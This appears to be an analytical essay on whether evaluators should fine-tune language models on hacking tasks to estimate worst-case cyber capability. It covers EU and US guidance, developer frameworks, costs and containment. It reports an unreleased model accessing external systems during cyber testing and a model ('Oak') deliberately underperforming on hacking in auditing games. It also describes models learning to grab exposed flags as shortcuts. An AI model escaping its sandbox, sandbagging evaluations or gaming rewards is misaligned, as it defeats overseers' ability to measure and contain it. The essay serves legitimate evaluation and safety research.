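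Memorization may be a bigger problem on older tests. Milner and colleagues cite CTFusion, a study in which agents solved 14.4% of NYU CTF but only 6.3% of the challenges in live competitions, though the live challenges may have been harder. In the same study, giving an agent web search raised its score from 12.59% to 24.07%, and several of the flags came from published solutions.

Shortcuts can also get into training data. Milner and colleagues point out that CTF-Dojo checked whether a trajectory produced the right flag, but not how the model found it. A model that imitates such trajectories may learn to look for exposed flags, which would raise its score on similar puzzles but be of little use to an attacker. Xiaomi's reward reduces this problem for crashes by checking which flaw the model triggered, but this check has no direct equivalent in a CTF where any route to the flag counts.

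### Isolating the effect of security training

Test faults distort a comparison less when an evaluator runs two versions of one model on the same tasks, because many of the faults affect both scores equally. The distortion is greater between releases, where developers often use different harnesses, budgets and corrected versions of a benchmark. For example, Xiaomi's 94.0% and GLM-5.3's 85.3% on CyberGym come from different checks, so comparing them doesn't establish which model is better.

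Even perfect tests couldn't separate the effect of security training from the effects of other changes in a new release. A model that writes better code, keeps track of longer sessions and recovers from errors will probably also hack better, even if it wasn't trained on hacking.

Xiaomi released two versions of the same nine-billion-parameter model, one trained with RL on programming and the other with RL on security. Scoring the programming version on the security test would show how much of the 15.7-point gain comes from general practice with tools. If the programming version gained almost as much, a developer could substantially raise a model's hacking ability without training it on any hacking tasks. If it gained little, an evaluator would have good reason to train specifically on hacking, even when the developer has already trained the model extensively on programming.

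## What evaluators are asked to do, what they report and what it costs

Whether evaluators train a model on hacking depends partly on the frameworks developers publish for testing dangerous abilities and on the standards public bodies have begun to issue. The main European and American documents both name fine-tuning as a way to raise a model's score, but neither requires security training for every model.

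### What the European code requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a set of commitments that developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can choose to sign. Those that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models. Its chairs assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text.

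Signatories promise that their elicitation will be at least state of the art, "such as by" adjusting computing power, harness and tools, and by fine-tuning and prompting. Under the code's glossary, whatever follows the word "including" is a minimum requirement, but the passage on elicitation uses "such as" instead. Fine-tuning is therefore an example, and a signatory could keep its promise without it.

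Signatories also promise to at least match the elicitation abilities of the attackers relevant to the risk. If those attackers could train the model, a signatory that only prompts it would have to show that training adds little. The code therefore comes close to requiring training for a leading open-weight model, although this is an interpretation and regulators may disagree.

The requirement has exceptions. A simpler method is enough if it conclusively rules out the risk. The lighter tests that signatories run during development don't have to meet the elicitation standard, which applies to the full assessment before release. A signatory can also skip independent outside evaluation if its model scores no higher than an accepted "safe reference model" on light benchmarks and no other known difference makes it riskier. That comparison could miss that one model would gain more from training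 than the other.

The code also mentions fine-tuning in its rules on safeguards. Signatories have to check whether their safeguards withstand attempts to defeat them, such as fine-tuning the model to remove them. Even a thorough check may not show how much further training would improve the model's hacking ability.

From 2 August 2026, the Commission can demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A recall can take a model off the market, but it can't delete copies that people have already downloaded.

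### What the American draft recommends

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* recommends that evaluators maximise a model's performance by adjusting prompts and the harness, by fine-tuning, or by other means. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, then part of the US standards agency NIST, issued this voluntary guideline in January 2025 as a second draft for public comment.

If attackers could put in more effort than the evaluators did, the evaluators should account for that gap when interpreting the results. This is more lenient than the European code, which requires its signatories to match the attacker. It is also more realistic about states, whose efforts no evaluator can fully match.

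The institute suggests starting with cheap tests and moving to more expensive ones if the results are unclear or point to a risk. A model that does badly on the cheap tests might therefore never reach the training stage. In its appendix on hacking, the institute concedes that a limited test can't reproduce what many attackers and security experts will work out after a release, and that better ways to estimate the difference between the two are still needed.

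### What companies promise

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, compared the safety frameworks of twelve developers as of April 2026. OpenAI aims "to approximate the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors" and adjusts its effort to the access it expects them to have. This approach fits its decision to train gpt-oss, which anyone can modify. It would justify less training for a closed model, unless OpenAI assumed someone might steal the weights.

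Microsoft's framework says evaluators should extrapolate from the resources they used to those an attacker would have. Meta's framework calls for modelling competent and motivated adversaries. In the passages Zhang reproduces, only G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, mentions fine-tuning. But Zhang compared descriptions of attackers, not rules for elicitation, so the comparison doesn't show whether Anthropic or Google DeepMind requires fine-tuning. Google DeepMind's researchers include it in their definition of elicitation.

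| Document | Force | Position on fine-tuning to raise capability |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Commitment for companies that sign | An example of state-of-the-art elicitation; hard to avoid if relevant attackers would train |
| US draft | Voluntary recommendation | One of several ways evaluators should maximise performance |
| OpenAI's framework | Company policy | Depends on what attackers with the expected access would do |
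| Microsoft's framework | Company policy | Evaluators should extrapolate to attackers' resources |

These policies can change quickly. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version of its framework.

### Who the attacker is supposed to be

A promise to match the attacker means little unless someone has described that attacker. Zhang found that five of the twelve frameworks (those of Anthropic, Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI) don't describe one for hacking. Others use labels such as "low-skilled actor" (Microsoft) or "professional hackers" (OpenAI). Amazon gives slightly more detail, describing someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking.

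Magic, a small developer of programming models, is the only one to specify a budget and time limit for a hacker. The attacker it describes has the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months, and $1 million to spend on computing. At the average cost per attempt that AISI reports, that budget would pay for a substantial RL run, so an evaluator would have to consider training if this attacker could obtain the weights.

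Zhang proposes describing every attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Developers would choose the profile before running the tests, much as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial. This would stop them from picking an attacker who fits the results. The list has no separate entry for training data, even though a private collection of exploits can be a major advantage.

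Zhang also points out that the developers with the most detailed profiles mostly keep their weights private. DeepSeek, MiniMax and other leading open-weight developers have largely not published profiles, even though their models are the easiest for attackers to train.

### What developers report

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the elicitation methods that eight developers reported for their models. The table shows the survey's findings on hacking tests, along with OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss and AISI's comparison of open and closed models. "Unknown" means the survey gives no answer. Developers may well have done more than they reported.

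| Model | Elicitation reported for hacking tests | Helpful-only version | Version trained on hacking for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | SFT, RL, retries, changes to the harness | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Flexible token limits, changes to the harness, tools | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-5 | pass@12 scores, tools | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 attempts, harness, tools, prompting | Unknown | Unknown |
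| Llama 4, Grok 4, DeepSeek R1, GLM-4.6, Qwen3-Max | None mentioned | Unknown | Unknown |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (tested by AISI) | Token budgets, retries | No | No |

Two of the unknowns are Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic reported using helpful-only versions of Claude in its tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the survey doesn't record any use of them in hacking tests. OpenAI reported that it custom-trained GPT-5 "where relevant", for example to make helpful-only versions, but didn't say for which tests. That training could have included security tasks, but the wording gives no particular reason to think so.

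OpenAI's work on gpt-oss is therefore the only case in the table where an evaluator is known to have trained a model on hacking to estimate the most it could do. The five models with no reported elicitation include Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1, which anyone can download and train.

Regulators may know more than the public does. Under the European code, signatories keep detailed records of their evaluations for the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, but they can publish only a summary and leave out sensitive material. Developers have good reason not to publish methods for making a model better at hacking, but they could still report whether they trained the model on security tasks, how much computing they used and how far the score rose. These facts would let outsiders judge whether a low score was due to a weak model or a weak test. The UK AI Security Institute has called for shared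 elicitation practices and published a checklist to encourage them.

### The price of a training run

The case for routine training is strongest for open-weight models. A developer can improve the safeguards on a service after launch, but it can't update or withdraw weights that people have copied. Attackers can train those weights for years, so one more test before release seems worth the small extra effort.

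The cost of a worst-case test relative to the cost of development depends on the model. Suppose an evaluator trains a leading model on 1,000 tasks, with 16 attempts at each, and every attempt costs $10. One pass through the tasks costs $160,000, and ten passes cost $1.6 million. Prompting the same model ten times on each of 100 test tasks costs $10,000. A developer running its own model would pay less, and Xiaomi probably spent only about $100,000 on the security part of its RL. But for gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed an attacker with a budget in the millions, and the computing that produced the model may have cost only about $4 million. A full worst-case test could therefore add a good deal to the cost of developing a small model.

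Computing power may also be easier to supply than the human work. Somebody has to build practice machines, write reliable checks, keep the test tasks separate and work out why a run has stalled. Developers and institutes can reuse most of this work on the next model, so the first worst-case estimate takes far more effort than later ones. This one-off effort is a weak argument against routine training, but a stronger one against asking every small developer to build the same setup separately.

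### Time and access

Under the European code, at least 20 business days is an appropriate period for most evaluations. In that time, evaluators have to design or adapt the tests, debug and run them, and analyse the results. A team that already has its tasks and training software could probably fit in a modest RL run, but one starting from nothing could not.

A tight deadline also makes a negative result less convincing, because a model may make almost no progress for a long time and then improve abruptly. Sun and colleagues trained a model that did this.

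Outside evaluators usually can't train a closed model at all. The code calls for signatories to give evaluation teams adequate access, which can include, where appropriate, a model's gradients, the quantities that training uses to adjust the weights. Teams should also get the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model, "if it exists". The code warns that deeper access can put the model's security at risk.

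The developer could run the training itself on tasks supplied by the outside evaluator, who would hold back others for the final test. This way, the weights would never leave the company. But the evaluator would have to trust that the developer made a real effort, because a careless run produces a reassuringly low score. Access to the training records and the right to ask for another run with different settings would help. METR, by contrast, could comment on OpenAI's method for gpt-oss but didn't direct the training.

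### How long an estimate lasts

Models may improve so quickly that a careful estimate is soon out of date. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. At that rate of about 16 points a month, ordinary progress would match a ten-point gain from extra training in less than three weeks.

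This comparison exaggerates the usual pace of improvement because it uses an unusually large jump between two quite different products. But an attacker who can wait a few months for a better open-weight model has less reason to spend a million dollars training the current one. AISI found that open models trail closed ones by only four to seven months, which makes waiting more attractive.

The estimate is useful even when models are improving quickly. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what that model could do now, because the harm might come before a better model is available. The estimate also shows how much prompted tests tend to miss, which helps evaluators judge the next model.

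### A better attacker in the building

If worst-case training works, the evaluator ends up with a model that is better at hacking than the one the developer plans to release and that probably refuses nothing. Anyone who stole it would not have to do the training themselves. The safety of a model trained for hacking clearly depends on secrecy, and the US draft advises organisations to develop such a model only once they have sufficiently reduced the risk of theft. Under the European code, signatories encrypt unreleased weights and keep a register of every device that stores them. An evaluator can also delete the trained weights after the test, but then cannot check the result later.

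OpenAI did not release the version of gpt-oss that it trained to hack, but other developers have published such models. Examples include a nine-billion-parameter model that Xiaomi trained with RL on security tasks and the WhiteRabbitNeo models, which their creators tuned for offensive security. Publication lets other researchers check the claimed gain and test the model in a different harness. The danger depends mostly on whether the trained model is better than what is already freely available. A small model that is still weaker than the downloadable model it learned from gives attackers a cheaper tool but little new ability, while a trained version of the best open-weight model could give them both. It is reasonable to publish the first and withhold the second, although it may take thorough testing to tell them apart.

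Training can also go wrong. eWeek reported in August 2026 that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. OpenAI responded by tightening its sandboxes (the sealed environments in which models run), network access and permissions, and by pausing its largest planned RL run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for urgency. One was an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The other was early evidence suggesting that Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, might reach "Critical", the level above High in OpenAI's framework.

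The paused run was part of ordinary development, not a worst-case test, so the pause doesn't show that training for elicitation is too dangerous. But RL on hacking tasks is riskier than a prompted test because it involves so many more attempts. If each attempt has a chance e of reaching a real system, the chance that at least one of N attempts does so is

1 − (1 − e)^N

| Activity | Attempts | Chance of at least one escape if e is 1 in 100,000 |
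|---|---|---|
| Prompted test | 1,000 | 1% |
| One pass of RL | 16,000 | 15% |
| Ten passes of RL | 160,000 | 80% |

The chance of escape per attempt is an invented figure, and good containment could make it far smaller. It could also rise during training, because if a model finds the flag by leaving its practice machine and the checker accepts the flag, RL makes that behaviour more likely. Evaluators should make sure that an escape never earns a reward, and stop the run as soon as one occurs.

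SFT avoids most of this risk because the model learns from finished recordings and runs no commands during training. For a very capable model, an evaluator might reasonably start with SFT and then use RL only in an environment with no internet access. Such an environment costs more to build and stops the model from browsing the web, which a real attacker would let it do.

### Whether defenders need such models

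Some researchers think defenders should train hacking agents whatever evaluators decide. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that sophisticated attacks have taken experts so much time to build that attackers either concentrated on a few valuable targets or used generic tools on many. AI agents could tailor attacks to thousands of neglected systems, and a criminal who pays little per attempt can profit even if most attempts fail.

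Refusals and other safeguards won't stop criminals who run their own copy of an open-weight model. Zhuo, who also led the CTF-Dojo work, concludes with colleagues that defenders must first find out what hacking agents can do. They want developers to move from agents that follow a fixed workflow to agents trained to find flaws in real software. The trained agents would work only in audited cyber ranges, and developers would use their findings to train separate agents that can only defend.

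The economic argument is a convincing reason to expect more attacks, but it is less clearly a reason to train models. If criminals can profit from a low success rate, they can use existing models without further training, and defenders could learn a lot by doing the same. An agent that can "only defend" is also hard to build, because finding flaws is just as useful for attack.

Finding a flaw helps defenders only once someone fixes it. The US draft warns that organisations are slow to install patches and that many old systems no longer receive any. An attacker needs to find only one machine that nobody has updated. Training a model to find flaws therefore helps defenders most when the model's owners can also get the flaws fixed before similar models reach attackers.

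A worst-case test could still serve both purposes. If an evaluator has trained a model to find flaws in real software, not reporting the flaws it finds would be wasteful. But a defensive project needs to use the model for months, whereas an evaluator might want to delete it within weeks. Combining the two means keeping a dangerous model for longer, so the defensive benefit has to justify the added risk of theft.

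### Deciding when to train

The simplest rule is to train only models whose weights the developer intends to publish. Attackers can train these models themselves, and the developer can't take them back. The rule would exclude most of the leading models, which are closed, and so avoid creating the most dangerous attack models.

But thieves can steal closed weights, and some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through an online service. Du and colleagues improved a closed model's results by training an open model to direct it. A developer could cover much of this gap by training a second model to direct its closed one, or by testing what its own fine-tuning service allows. Both are closer to what most attackers could do than training the closed model itself.

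Evaluators can also choose their level of effort according to the attacker. The first and third profiles in the table come from work on preventing the theft of model weights, but they can also serve as budgets for misuse. RAND, a research organisation, produced the first, which Zhang summarises. The number of attempts is how many the attacker could make by spending the whole budget on them, at an assumed $10 each.

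| Attacker | Budget | Affordable attempts | Elicitation to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| One skilled person with a few weeks (RAND) | Up to $10,000 | 1,000 | Prompting, retries, perhaps training a small model |
| Talented undergraduate with three months (Magic) | $1 million | 100,000 | RL on a large model, using public tasks |
| Ten security professionals with several months (EU code) | Up to €1 million | About 100,000 | RL with better tasks and a specialised harness |

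An advantage of this approach is that a developer who doesn't train the model has to name an attacker who couldn't train it either. It also shows that skill can matter more than money, since the last two attackers have similar budgets but would probably get different results. The main weakness is that a developer can choose a modest attacker and treat the evaluation as complete. Developers would be less tempted to do this if an outside body set the attacker profiles.

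An evaluator could also train only when a model's prompted score comes close to a danger threshold. Let s be the prompted score, T the threshold and g the largest gain that training could plausibly produce. Training can change the decision only if

s < T ≤ s + g

Suppose the threshold is 60% and the evaluator expects training to add at most 15 points. A model that scores 20% would stay below the threshold even after training, and one that scores 65% has already crossed it. Only a model that scores between 45% and 60% needs the extra test. Similarly, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company could not rule out critical abilities in Astra, based on its evaluations and expert assessments. Training Astra further on hacking could hardly have lowered its rating.

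The rule saves a lot of work if g is small and well known. A modest g may be reasonable for models with extensive agent training, such as gpt-oss. But Normann and colleagues raised a small model's score by 52 points. With g set that high, a model with a prompted score of 8% would need training, as would almost every other model below the threshold. The rule also fails if a model hides its ability. Oak, the model in the auditing games that underperformed only on hacking, could have scored too low to trigger the training that would have exposed its underperformance.

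Evaluators could reduce both problems by training at least one model from each new generation, whatever its prompted score. This would give them a measured g for similar models and an occasional check for hidden ability. For models they don't train, they could add that gain to the prompted score as a safety margin. The US draft allows for this, suggesting that organisations estimate how much elicitation might improve after release and include the estimate in their assessment. The margin would still be partly a guess. As Barnett and Thiergart point out, developers know their protections have to go beyond what an evaluation has demonstrated, but they can't be certain how far.
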